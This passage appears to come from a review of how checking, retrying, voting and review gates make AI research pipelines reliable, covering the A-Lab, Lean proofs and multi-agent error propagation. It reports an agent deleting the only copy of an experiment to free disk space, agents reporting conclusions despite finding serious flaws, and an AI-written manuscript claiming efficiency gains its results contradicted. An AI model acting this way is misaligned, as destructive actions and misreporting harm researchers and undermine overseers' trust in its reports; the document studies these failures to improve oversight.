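If every recipe had had the same independent 30% chance of working, six attempts per target would have produced about 88% of the targets. The shortfall suggests that failures clustered on particular targets. Seventeen targets never formed, 11 of them because the reactions were too slow. Longer heating or regrinding might have helped, but the program could not choose either. When people reground samples and heated them to higher temperatures, two more targets formed. For three others, the stability calculations were probably wrong, so there may be no recipe to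 find.

Retrying also requires a reliable way to recognise success. The original paper reported 130 successful recipes, and the corrected percentage implies about 106. The correction therefore dropped five compounds and about 24 successful recipes, so several recipes had probably seemed to produce the same doubtful compound. Their agreement would have been weak evidence, because the same software had interpreted all the patterns.

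A false success was also unlikely to be discovered later in the campaign. Unlike an optimiser that keeps testing near its best results, the A-Lab stopped looking for better recipes once it had classified the target as made.

### Which stages caused the trouble

The contested errors came from choosing targets and interpreting measurements. Because the database contained only ordered crystals, an ordered version of a known disordered compound could pass as a material that nobody had made. The A-Lab then judged its product against a pattern simulated from that ordered crystal. The assumption of order, which made the calculations manageable, thus became part of the test for success, and each success seemed to confirm the prediction. The original paper concluded that calculations could identify "new, stable and synthesizable materials", but the corrected version omits "new" and "stable".

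The robots' work was not in dispute. The atomic spacing in the Mg₃NiO₄ sample was about a quarter of the way from pure magnesium oxide's to pure nickel oxide's, as expected for a random mixture with one nickel atom for every three magnesium atoms. The powder therefore apparently had the composition the recipe called for.

Szymanski and colleagues report an average fault rate of about 3.9% across the A-Lab's stations over a year and a half, and people could repair one station while the others kept working. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes students receiving alerts at night about jammed racks and spilled samples and logging in to try to fix them. The 3.9% rate would not include a weighing error that triggered no alarm, but neither side has suggested that such faults explain the disputed results.

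More reliable robots would therefore have done little to prevent the dispute. Searching for known disordered versions of each target before loading the powders could have raised doubts about two thirds of the compounds in the critics' table. Dairaghi reports that the group's newer X-ray software flags ambiguous results for a human expert. That should help with patterns like the four inconclusive ones, but an expert who sees only flagged patterns could still miss a disordered sample that the software matches to an ordered crystal with high confidence.

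## How checking, retrying and voting can make a long chain reliable

The A-Lab made most of its targets even though most of its recipes failed, because it could try again. Retrying can also make a long chain of research steps more reliable. Without retries, the product rule gives twenty steps that are each 95% reliable only a 36% chance of all succeeding.

### The arithmetic of a second chance

Suppose a check follows each step. It catches a share d of wrong outputs, never rejects a correct one, and sends every rejected output back for a fresh attempt. The step gets it right the first time with probability p. With probability (1 − p)d it makes an error that the check catches, and then it starts again with the same chances as before. If R is the probability that the output finally accepted is correct, then R = p + (1 − p)d × R, which gives

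R = p / (1 − (1 − p)d).

The alternative is to run the step three times and keep the answer that at least two attempts agree on. All three attempts are right with probability p³, and exactly two are right with probability 3p²(1 − p), so the vote is right with probability 3p² − 2p³.

| Method, with p = 95% | Reliability of one step | Reliability of twenty steps | Average attempts per step |
|---|---|---|---|
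| No check | 95% | 36% | 1 |
| Check that catches 80% of errors, then retry | 98.96% | 81% | 1.04 |
| Check that catches 95% of errors, then retry | 99.74% | 95% | 1.05 |
| Majority of three attempts | 99.28% | 86% | 3 |

Retrying adds little work, because most steps need only one attempt. Voting triples the work, and retrying with a check that caught 86% of errors would be just as reliable. But voting can be used without knowing what a correct answer looks like, as long as there is a way to tell whether two answers are the same.

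### False alarms and stubborn errors

Real checks also reject good work. If f is the share of correct outputs that the check rejects, the formula becomes

R = p(1 − f) / (p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − d)).

When f equals d, this reduces to p, because the check is then no better than throwing outputs away at random. The AI auditor that Luo and colleagues tested came close to this when it saw only the finished paper, catching 47.0% of faulty projects and flagging 44.3% of sound ones. A check with those rates after each of twenty steps would raise pipeline reliability from 36% to only 38%, and each step would take 1.8 attempts on average. With the logs and code, the auditor caught 78.3% and wrongly flagged 30.0%, which would give 72%. (Luo and colleagues measured these rates on whole projects, so applying them to single steps is only an illustration.)

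The formula also assumes that each retry is independent of earlier attempts. An agent that misreads an ambiguous instruction may misread it every time. Suppose half of the 5% of errors recur in this way, so that 2.5% of steps fail on every attempt. With a check that catches 80% of errors, the chance that all twenty steps succeed falls from 81% to 54%. Unlimited retries do harm here, because the agent keeps submitting wrong answers until the check misses one. A limit on attempts would turn some of these undetected errors into reported failures.

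Stronger models may correct a smaller share of their errors. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a review of research on long tasks, describes a comparison of three models. GPT-3.5 answered 66% of questions correctly and then fixed 26.8% of its errors without outside help, while the strongest model answered 94% correctly but fixed only 16.7%. The proposed explanation is that a strong model's remaining errors are deeper and harder for it to detect. The strongest model still finished with far fewer errors, and these are old models, so the result is mostly a reason not to assume that self-correction improves with other abilities.

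A retry also works only if the failed attempt left its inputs intact. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The benchmark scored the run as solved. In a laboratory, a failed attempt may use up the sample. Something also has to force the retry, because the agents in AutoResearchEval often found a serious flaw in their own work and reported the conclusion anyway.

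### Voters that share a mistake

Stubborn errors limit voting too. If all three attempts make the same mistake on 2.5% of steps, and their other errors are independent, all twenty steps succeed 58% of the time instead of 86%. Adding voters cannot raise this above about 60%.

*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives a formula in which N voters whose correctness has a correlation of ρ carry as much information as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent voters. If ρ is 0.3, fifteen voters are equivalent to about three independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to only slightly more. When the voters are repeated samples from one model, the vote settles on that model's most common answer, whether or not it is right.

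Having different models vote helps less than one might hope, because they often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was correct 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The comparison with the best model somewhat understates the value of voting, because people do not always know beforehand which model will be best. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models were more likely to share mistakes if they came from the same developer or if both were accurate, so the problem could grow as models improve.

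Choosing voters for their differences brings a modest gain. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared diverse groups of models with equally capable but less diverse groups, and the diverse groups gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks. The largest reduction was 4.3 wrong answers per 100 questions, on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test. There the diverse groups also gave 1.2 fewer correct answers per 100 questions and left 5.5 more unanswered. That may be a good trade for a pipeline, because a missing answer is easier to notice than a wrong one.

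### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

The idea of using votes to control errors dates back at least to John von Neumann's *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, a set of lectures from 1952 published in 1956. Von Neumann asked how a machine could compute reliably if every component sometimes failed. As a chain of such components gets longer, its output eventually becomes no better than a coin toss.

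His remedy was to run three copies of a circuit and feed their outputs into a component that passes on the majority signal. Unlike the simple voting formula, his analysis allowed this component to fail as well. If each copy is wrong with probability η and the voting component fails with probability ε, the result is wrong with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

When this is applied repeatedly, the error settles slightly above ε if ε is below 1/6. With components that fail 8% of the time, for example, it levels off at about 10% however long the chain. If ε is 1/6 or more, the error climbs to 50% despite the voting. In either case, the final output cannot be more reliable than the last component that handles it.

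That argument assumes that every vote is among three independent copies of the same signal. To guarantee this for any circuit, von Neumann needed components that failed less than 0.73% of the time, and the number of components tripled with each additional layer. A calculation 160 layers deep would have needed more components than there are electrons in the universe, by his estimate.

Von Neumann therefore proposed a second design, which replaced each wire with a bundle of wires carrying the same signal. A bundle meant "yes" if at least 93% of its wires were active and "no" if at most 7% were, and extra components regularly restored bundles that had drifted towards the middle. With components that failed 0.5% of the time, a bundle of 1,000 wires malfunctioned about 3% of the time, while one of 10,000 malfunctioned less than once in a billion operations. Practical machines would have needed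 bundles of roughly 20,000 wires, which he considered infeasible with the technology of the day.

The design also had to shuffle the wires to keep their errors independent. Otherwise, he warned, it could happen that "the machine remembers its mistakes, so to speak, and thereafter perpetuates them."

Both of his conditions apply to research agents. Ordinary software can count votes almost perfectly when the answers are numbers or labels, but the voting component can fail too if a language model has to decide whether two paragraphs reach the same conclusion. Attempts that share a model, a prompt or an earlier summary are also not independent, so they can make the same mistake.

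### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting to help a language model solve the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks require at least 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). In earlier tests, leading models usually failed beyond five or six disks, which take 31 and 63 moves.

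Meyerson and colleagues gave every move to a new agent. Its prompt contained the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and it had to return one move and the resulting position. The strategy was to move the smallest disk clockwise on every other turn, and in between to make the only legal move that doesn't move the smallest disk. The agents didn't see any earlier history, so they couldn't imitate mistakes in it.

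At each step, the software collected answers until one had three more votes than any other. In the worst case, where all wrong answers are the same, a lead of k votes selects the right answer with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

If the model were wrong once in a thousand moves, a single attempt at each move would have practically no chance of completing the puzzle. Requiring a lead of two votes would raise the chance to about 35%, and a lead of three would raise it to about 99.9%. The lead required grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. In the earlier example of twenty steps at 95%, a lead of three would give 99.7% reliability for about 3.3 attempts per step, compared with 86% from a fixed vote of three. Requiring a lead works better because it collects more votes only when the answers disagree.

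The software also discarded any answer longer than 750 tokens or badly formatted, instead of trying to repair it. Long answers were wrong about 10% of the time, and shorter ones about 0.1%, because long answers often contained confused, circular reasoning. Discarding them hardly changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. This is a reason for a pipeline to reject a malformed handoff even when software could guess what it meant.

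The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason at length before answering. The model's errors were close to independent. When the researchers ran it twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps, no step was wrong both times. One step of the full run still took 18 votes. In the wrong answers the paper prints for that step, the model mistook the bottom disk on one peg for the top one. Those answers gave different resulting positions, which split the wrong votes between two candidates.

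A short program can also solve the puzzle, as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge. They chose it to test whether a model could carry out a very long series of instructions, not whether it could find the solution. That makes the experiment good evidence that per-step errors need not accumulate, but the puzzle has several properties that research usually lacks:

- The strategy was known in advance, and every step had one correct answer.
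- A few lines of text described the entire state, so a handoff could include everything the next agent needed.
- Two correct answers matched exactly, which made votes easy to count. Two good analyses of the same dataset may differ in many harmless ways.

The method also needs the correct answer to be more common than any particular wrong one. If most agents design an experiment with the same flaw, as in the FIRE-Bench task on race and medical predictions, a vote will select that design and make it look well supported.

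Small steps matter because agents rarely agree on a long sequence of decisions. By the paper's formulas, cost grows exponentially with the number of moves each agent must make. Mistakes are also easier to find in short pieces of work. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) found that on the longest quarter of agent runs, models' ability to locate the first error fell more than their ability to judge individual steps.

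But someone has to divide the work, and Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether there are important problems that nobody can divide this way. In a preliminary experiment, agents proposed ways to break up multiplications and voted on them. They solved every test with five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. This is a step towards automatic planning, although multiplication has one right answer. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) places the million-step system within a broader theory of reliable networks, but excludes debates between agents because an agent's messages can be persuasive and wrong. Many discussions about how to design or interpret an experiment are closer to a debate than to a vote on which disk to move next.

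### Mathematics, where checking is cheap

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an AI model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on, so the error carried over into both undetected.

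About 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for software to check them. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) points out that none of the three withdrawn papers came with Lean code.

Lean uses a small core program, the kernel, to check that each step of a proof follows from the axioms and earlier results. If the kernel accepts a complete proof, the formal statement is true given those axioms, no matter who or what wrote the proof. A sign error that broke the argument would make the check fail. The kernel could itself have a bug, and Lean has had one such bug, but other programs can check the same proof independently (de Moura, 2026, *Lean*).

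Such a check is especially valuable for hard problems. Suppose an AI system finds a correct proof on only 1% of attempts and keeps trying until a check accepts one. If the check catches 80% of wrong proofs, the accepted proof will be correct only about 5% of the time, because wrong proofs are so much more common. If it catches 99.9%, the accepted proof will be correct 91% of the time. With a perfect check, the accepted proof will always be correct, though the system will need an average of 100 attempts to find it.

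Companies already build pipelines around this gate. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes a system from the company Axiom that translates a problem into Lean, develops a proof and has a separate checker verify every step. The system has solved some open problems in about 24 hours without human help. Checking is also becoming accessible to individuals. Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own papers.

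The checker tests a proof against the formal statement, which may differ from what the mathematician meant. Xena gives a short piece of Lean code that appears to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and Lean would reject any proof of it. A more dangerous mistranslation would produce a statement that is true and provable but different from the intended one.

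An expert can often read the statement easily, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. Axiom's system proved a formal version of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite symmetries. Its statement relies on definitions in about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

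A Lean proof may also cover less than the paper does. Of 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper "came with Lean code" could still assume that the code proved the conjecture. This is the same kind of handoff error as losing a caveat in a summary.

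Somebody also has to run the check and look for gaps. Lean lets authors write "sorry" in place of an unfinished proof, and noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* warns that one such placeholder lets everything built on it pass the check. Software can easily search for these placeholders, but running the check can take more effort. When Anthropic produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Xena's author ran out of memory trying to compile it and needed a machine with 96 processor cores. For many of the OpenAI papers, nobody had done all the recommended tests by November, though Xena's author saw no reason to expect the papers to fail.

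The checker doesn't test whether a result matters or whether a paper treats earlier work properly. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) reports a dispute over academic norms, not over whether the proofs were valid. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues welcome AI's skill at formal proof but warn that formalising everything as fast as possible could do lasting damage.

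### Which stages are easiest to check

Few research outputs have anything like a proof checker. The table ranks research outputs roughly from easiest to hardest to check. The order is a judgement and will vary between fields.

| Output | A practical check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Copied file or structured message | Software compares contents, row counts and units | A value that was wrong before the handoff |
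| Formal proof | A proof checker runs it | A statement that does not say what its author meant |
| Code or calculation | Software runs it on cases with known answers | Errors that those cases do not trigger |
| Method for raising a score | A separate evaluator tests it on hidden data | A score that does not measure the real goal |
| Claim from the literature | A reader compares it with the cited passage | Relevant papers that the search never found |
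| Data analysis | A second analyst starts again from the raw data | Faults in the data themselves |
| Physical measurement | The laboratory runs controls, repeats or a second instrument | A bias that affects every measurement |
| Interpretation | Experts look for other explanations | An explanation that nobody considers |
| Research question and experimental design | Experts review the plan, or the project runs to its end | Flaws that only later work reveals |

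Testing the weather agent's faulty formula on a made-up forecast with a known error would have revealed the mistake in seconds, but checking a new crystal may require another instrument and an expert.

Rahman and colleagues provide some evidence for the order. They used Scout, a small checker they had trained, to choose the best of several attempts by the same agent. This cut the failure rate almost in half on tasks at a computer terminal, from 18.2% to 9.8%. The rate fell only from 24.4% to 22.0% on software repairs, and from 49.9% to 46.8% on biological data analysis. Scout was not trained on the biology tasks, which may explain part of the difference.

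FIRE-Bench traced most of its errors to planning and drawing conclusions, which rank among the steps that take the most effort to check. Easy checks on other steps cannot make up for those errors. If such checks raised nineteen steps to 99.9% reliability but experimental design stayed at 70%, the whole chain would succeed about 69% of the time. Making the other nineteen steps perfect would raise that only to 70%.

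## Where to put checks, and who can carry them out

Thoroughly checking every step is impractical in most pipelines, so a designer has to choose which outputs to check, how often, and whether software, another model or a person should check them. Where a check is placed matters because later stages can turn an error into something much harder to compare with its source.

### Following an error through four agents

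Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, planted errors in a pipeline of four agents that analysed company accounts. A researcher agent extracted figures from official filings. An analyst agent, which received only those figures, calculated changes and ratios. A writer agent turned the results into a report of 300 to 500 words, and a reviewer agent checked it for consistency without access to the filings.

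In the paper's example, Boeing's cost of sales is $63.1 billion, but the researcher agent gives $71.2 billion. The analyst uses the false figure to calculate an 8.3% rise. The writer attributes the rise to supply chain problems, and the reviewer approves the reasoning. Anyone who now doubts the 8.3% has to find the figures for both years and redo the calculation.

Singh and Pawar planted 346 errors across 140 questions immediately after the first stage. They changed dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points. Two detectors then searched each agent's output. GPT-4o looked for suspicious claims without access to the reference answers, and a simple program compared the numbers with those answers.

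| Output examined | Found by GPT-4o | Found by the program | Found by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's figures | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst's calculations | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer's report | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewed report | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Both detectors' performance fell most at the first handoff, where raw figures became calculations. The reviewer's stage had little effect because it barely changed the text.

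### What the survival figures measure

Another experiment tested three versions of the pipeline on Gemini 2.5 Flash: one without checks, one with a single check at the end, and one with a gate at each of the three handoffs. The paper gives several survival figures for different conditions.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 23.7% | Errors that neither detector found in the final report of the first experiment, which had no gates |
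| 60.7% | Errors still in the final report with no checks |
| 58.4% | Errors still in the final report with a check only at the end |
| 16.2% | Errors still in the final report with a gate at every handoff |
| 10.6% | The paper's theoretical prediction for a gate at every handoff |

Even with no checks, 39% of the planted errors disappeared, presumably because later agents left those numbers out. Some of the 23.7% may therefore have dropped out of the report rather than remained in it undetected.

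The large fall from 58.4% to 16.2% does not isolate the effect of timing. The gates passed corrections to the next agent, but no agent came after the end check, so it could only record errors and had almost no way to reduce error survival. A fairer comparison would let the end check send the report back for revision. The experiment is strong evidence that a check must be able to change the work, and weaker evidence that it must come early.

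Singh and Pawar also calculate an "escape probability" for each gate, which is the share of planted errors it did not flag. The three gates flagged 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the errors, so their escape probabilities are 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%. They conclude that nearly 90% of errors are beyond recovery once they are part of a narrative. But only about a quarter of the planted errors were still in the writer's output, so the third gate caught more than two fifths of those. In the first experiment, where no gates had removed anything, the program still found 67.1% of the errors in the final report.

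The three gates together caught 76.9% of the errors, only five more errors than the first gate caught alone. Multiplying the three escape probabilities had predicted that 10.6% would escape and 89% would be caught, but this assumes that the gates catch errors independently. All three used the same matching program, so if it mishandled a number's format at one handoff, it probably did so again at the next.

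The paper recommends putting resources into the first gate before the others. That is sensible for finding errors, since the second and third gates found few new ones. But the later gates also seem to have helped by repeating corrections that agents had ignored. The first gate flagged 75.4% of the errors, yet 70.2% of all errors were still in the analyst's output, so the analyst must often have kept using a number that the gate had rejected. If the later stages had then dropped errors at the same rate as in the pipeline without checks, about 46% would have survived instead of 16.2%.

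The gates raised the share of reports free of planted errors to 68.6%, from 20.0% with the end check. They also lowered a rating of the reports' consistency from 4.44 to 3.93 out of 5. Only one of 266 interventions rejected a correct value, so false alarms were not the reason. In about a third of the cases, a later agent removed the false number without putting in the right one, leaving a gap. The rating did not measure whether the figures were true, so a fluent report about a false number could score higher than an accurate one with a gap.

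### From company accounts to science

Singh and Pawar argue that the same process will occur wherever agents turn checkable facts into prose, though at different rates. The weather agent's mistake supports their argument. It inflated the errors, but the inflation cancelled out of every ratio, so a reader who saw only the ratios could not have found the fault.

The 16.2% is less likely to carry over, because the gates had an answer key. A research pipeline has something similar when it copies a number from a paper or counts the samples in a file, but not when it makes a new measurement. The planted errors were also fairly large. The paper did not test errors below 5%, and errors that small could matter a great deal in a calibration. All the planted errors were wrong numbers from one stage, whereas research agents also omit controls, choose unsuitable measures and draw conclusions that their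 data don't support.

The value of checking a claim against its original evidence probably does carry over. Luo and colleagues' auditor improved greatly when it received logs and code as well as the paper. It ran at the end of the project, so a late check can work if the pipeline has kept the evidence. Singh and Pawar did not test structured handoffs, which might preserve enough evidence to make some early gates unnecessary.

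### How often to check

The financial pipeline had obvious places for gates. A laboratory that repeats one loop for days, or an agent that works alone on a long analysis, may have no natural stopping point, so the designer has to choose how often to check.

Suppose silent errors arrive once every M hours on average, a check takes V hours, and the pipeline checks its work after every T hours. Checking adds V/T hours to each hour of work. If T is much shorter than M, the chance of an error in one stretch is about T/M. When the check finds an error, the pipeline repeats the whole stretch of T hours. It therefore loses T²/M hours per stretch on average, or T/M for each hour of work. The total overhead is

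V/T + T/M.

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The derivative with respect to T is −V/T² + 1/M, which is zero when

T = √(VM).

If errors arrive every 50 hours and a check takes one hour, the best interval is about 7 hours.

| Hours between checks | Time spent checking | Time spent repeating work | Total overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 4% | 54% |
| 5 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
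| 7 | 14% | 14% | 28% |
| 10 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 25 | 4% | 50% | 54% |

Any interval from 5 to 10 hours is nearly as good as the optimum, so a rough estimate of M is enough. This helps because silent errors are hard to count. Speeding up the check helps much more than perfecting the interval. If the check took 36 seconds instead of an hour, the pipeline could run it every 42 minutes with an overhead of under 3%.

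The rule assumes that errors arrive at a constant rate, that the check catches all of them and raises no false alarms, and that the pipeline can return to its last checked state and repeat the work successfully. It also counts only time, so the pipeline should check more often than the formula suggests if a false conclusion would do serious harm.

Some of these assumptions are easy to relax. If each check catches a share d of errors, independently of earlier checks, an error lasts through an average of 1/d stretches before a check finds it. The best interval becomes √(dVM), which is 5 hours in the example if d is 50%. The pipeline would also have to keep older saved states, because the latest one might already contain the error. But if repeated checks miss the same errors, as the financial gates mostly did, checking more often will not find them.

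The assumption of a constant error rate is also doubtful. In failed web-research runs, the first error was especially likely to occur near the beginning or the end, so an early check on the plan and another on the conclusions might work better than evenly spaced checks.

### Which handoff deserves a gate

Operations researchers have studied a similar problem in factories since the 1960s. A part moves through a series of machines, each of which may damage it, and any work done on an already defective part is wasted. The standard method, dynamic programming, works backwards from the last machine. At each possible inspection point, it compares the cost of inspecting with the expected cost of letting defects continue, assuming the best choices are made for the rest of the line.

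A single gate in a research pipeline is worth having if q × d × L is greater than c, where q is the chance that the work already contains an error, d is the detection rate, L is the loss if an error goes through, and c is the cost of the check.

When many similar items pass the same point, the best policy is to inspect all of them if inspecting one gains more than it costs, and none otherwise. This all-or-nothing rule fails when inspectors tire or have limited time, or when a small sample is enough to show that a machine has broken.

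Suppose three stages, each using one unit of resources and having a 5% chance of error, come before a stage that uses 20 units. The chance that at least one of the three has gone wrong is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%. Without a gate, the 20-unit stage wastes an average of 2.85 units per run on bad inputs. A gate before that stage that catches 80% of the errors saves about 2.3 units per run, not counting what the gate itself uses. If the gate also sends back 10% of sound work, repeating the three earlier stages uses about 0.26 units per run, which slightly reduces the saving.

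This saving assumes that someone would otherwise discover the error after the costly stage and repeat the work. If nobody would notice the error, the gate saves no money, but it still prevents about 11 spoiled runs in every 100.

A gate straight after the first stage would save only 0.8 units because it could not catch errors from the next two, which is a reason to wait until just before the expensive step. But the financial experiment suggests checking earlier, because errors become harder to recognise. Suppose the late gate catches only 50% of errors because the cheap stages summarise their evidence. It would then save 1.4 units, whereas a gate after each cheap stage, catching 80% each time, would save 2.3. The two extra gates would be worth adding if together they cost less than about 0.8 units. Showing the original records to the late gate might achieve the same thing for less.

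There are good reasons to put gates before costly or irreversible steps and before the pipeline discards evidence, and to let those gates stop the work. Several earlier cases fit these rules, though nobody designed them as tests. In the reaction campaign, the robot could not start until a technician had confirmed that the vials were in place. AEGIS, the checker for pipetting robots, checks the program before any sample is at risk. The A-Lab could have searched for known disordered versions of its targets before loading any powders. The agent that deleted the only copy of an experiment to free disk space needed a gate before the delete command. AutoResearchEval shows what happens when a check cannot stop the work, since its agents usually found a serious flaw but still reported the conclusion unrevised.

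The rules are incomplete because some faults appear only during the costly step. Inspecting a recipe, for example, would not have revealed that the droplet platform's backlight was about to shift. Even with a check before the experiment, the measurement still has to be checked afterwards.

### Mozi: human gates in drug discovery

In *Mozi*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) built gates like these into a system for the computational part of drug discovery. Its agents choose a protein to target, find molecules that might bind to it, create variants of the best ones and then optimise them. Each stage depends heavily on the one before, so if the system picks a form of the protein unrelated to the disease, hours of later computing are wasted.

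Software checks and cleans the files that pass between steps. For example, it repairs gaps in a protein structure before another program tries to fit molecules into it. At major decisions, the run pauses for an expert, who can approve the result, reject it, correct a setting or return the run to an earlier state. The agents work from running summaries, but the original files stay on disk, with a record of the agent, tool and settings that produced each one. An expert reviewing a later decision can therefore still examine the early evidence.

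In a run on Parkinson's disease, the expert replaced the software's method of locating the binding site with one based on a known molecule before the system screened 377,760 compounds. This was a good place for a check, because a wrong site could have invalidated every score that followed.

A run on sepsis shows what such gates can miss. Some candidate molecules crashed the program that estimates how well they bind. Mozi skipped the failed calculations and penalised those molecules in the final ranking. Cao and colleagues present this as robust error handling, and it did keep the run going. But a crash may indicate only a problem with the software, so penalising the molecule resembles the way the droplet program recorded a failed measurement as 180°.

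Cao and colleagues write in their abstract that Mozi has mechanisms that "completely mitigate error accumulation", which goes well beyond the evidence. The long runs covered three diseases, and the resulting molecules have predicted scores but haven't been tested in a laboratory. On the 54 classification questions in an 88-task benchmark, Mozi answered 33 correctly, compared with 20 for another agent system using the same model. That comparison is weak evidence about the gates, because the systems differed in many other ways. A direct test would run the same projects with and without the gates. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that human gates add work for users, and that the best number and placement depend on the task, the user's expertise, the computing cost and the acceptable risk.

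### Models as reviewers

Software can match numbers and validate files, but it cannot determine whether an experiment answers the research question. Another language model is the obvious candidate for that check because it is fast and can read every log.

A model needs access to the evidence to check even simple facts. Singh and Pawar asked four more models to find the planted errors in the researcher agent's raw figures, before any later stage had changed them. Detection ranged from 51.4% for Llama 3 70B to 87.0% for Qwen3.5. The models caught most of the altered percentages, some of which were plainly absurd, but missed between 14% and 51% of the altered dollar amounts. A 15% increase in a large company's costs is plausible, so a model can't rule it out by reasoning alone, without the filing. The paper doesn't report how often the models flagged correct figures, so even the 87% detection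 rate may come with many false alarms.

*From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) argues that reviewer agents often see the same evidence as the agent that wrote the report, so they can confirm that the report is internally consistent while missing an error made earlier in the research. In one of the paper's examples, The AI Scientist set out to reduce the computing needed to train a network without losing accuracy. Its method improved accuracy but used more computing. The manuscript still claimed better training efficiency and cited the accuracy as evidence. To catch this, a reviewer would have had to compare the result with the original goal, not just with the manuscript's account of it.

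As with voting, a second model with the same blind spots adds little. A reviewer with access to different evidence, such as the raw data or the original plan, may therefore be more useful than another copy of the same model reading the finished report.

Judging whether a project is worth doing is even harder, because there is no filing to check. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models agree with experienced AI safety researchers about research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals in response to safety questions. For each question, four researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark kept judgements that the researchers felt strongly about and pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs.

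The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researchers in 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were close to chance, even though they were among the best models on general tests of agents. Each score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so small differences between models mean little. But general progress has not brought an obvious improvement in this kind of judgement.

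The 77% agreement among researchers applies to pairs on which they had clear opinions, so people would probably agree less often about an ordinary pair. Before the discussions and the filtering for confidence, the researchers' estimated agreement was only 53%. Nobody carried out the projects to see which were better, so the benchmark measures agreement. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* also objected that the set-up gave too few resources for a considered opinion.

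Some results suggest that models could improve. Fable 5 reached 69% on 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models gave too much weight to how closely each one addressed it.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with the work that research communities pursued. The models were better at finding the directions a community works on than at turning them into concrete approaches. In blind reviews by experts, the AI proposals trailed human papers least in presentation and most in expected success. A reviewer who screens proposals by how well they read will therefore tend to pass weak ones.

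### People as reviewers

People have caught errors that agents missed. The operator of the reaction campaign saw that the robot was about to look for fluorine in a hydrogen spectrum. But that campaign ran at about one experiment an hour, slow enough for the operator to follow closely. An average Kosmos run executes 42,000 lines of code and covers 1,500 papers. At ten lines a minute, a person would need 70 hours to read the code alone.

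Automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output, makes this worse. Geoffrey Chang showed this bias before AI agents existed, when he trusted the program that mirrored his protein structures. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) cites a 2012 review of automation bias and warns that large volumes of AI-generated research could push reviewers to work faster and miss more. The paper does not measure how large this effect is for research agents.

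If faster reviewing lowers the detection rate, reviewing more work may not catch more errors. Suppose one output in ten is wrong, and a person has time to check ten outputs carefully, catching 80% of the errors. On average, that person finds 0.8 errors. If the same person instead skims forty outputs and catches 20% of the errors, they still find 0.8 on average, but about three wrong outputs now carry a human's approval.

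Making each claim easier to trace is one way to use a reviewer's time better. Rasheed and colleagues argue that as AI makes research reports easier to produce, auditing them becomes the bottleneck. They propose linking each claim to the evidence for and against it, and measuring how many claims have such links, whether the evidence supports the claims, whether conflicts are visible, and how much effort an audit takes. Whether this would make reviewers more accurate is still an open question. Good links could even encourage over-trust if readers treat a citation as proof, since the Kosmos statements that scientists rejected also had citations.

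Those scientists checked each statement without seeing Kosmos's evidence for it, which helped keep them from trusting Kosmos too much. Checking this way takes much longer than reading a report, so a pipeline can use it only for a few important claims.

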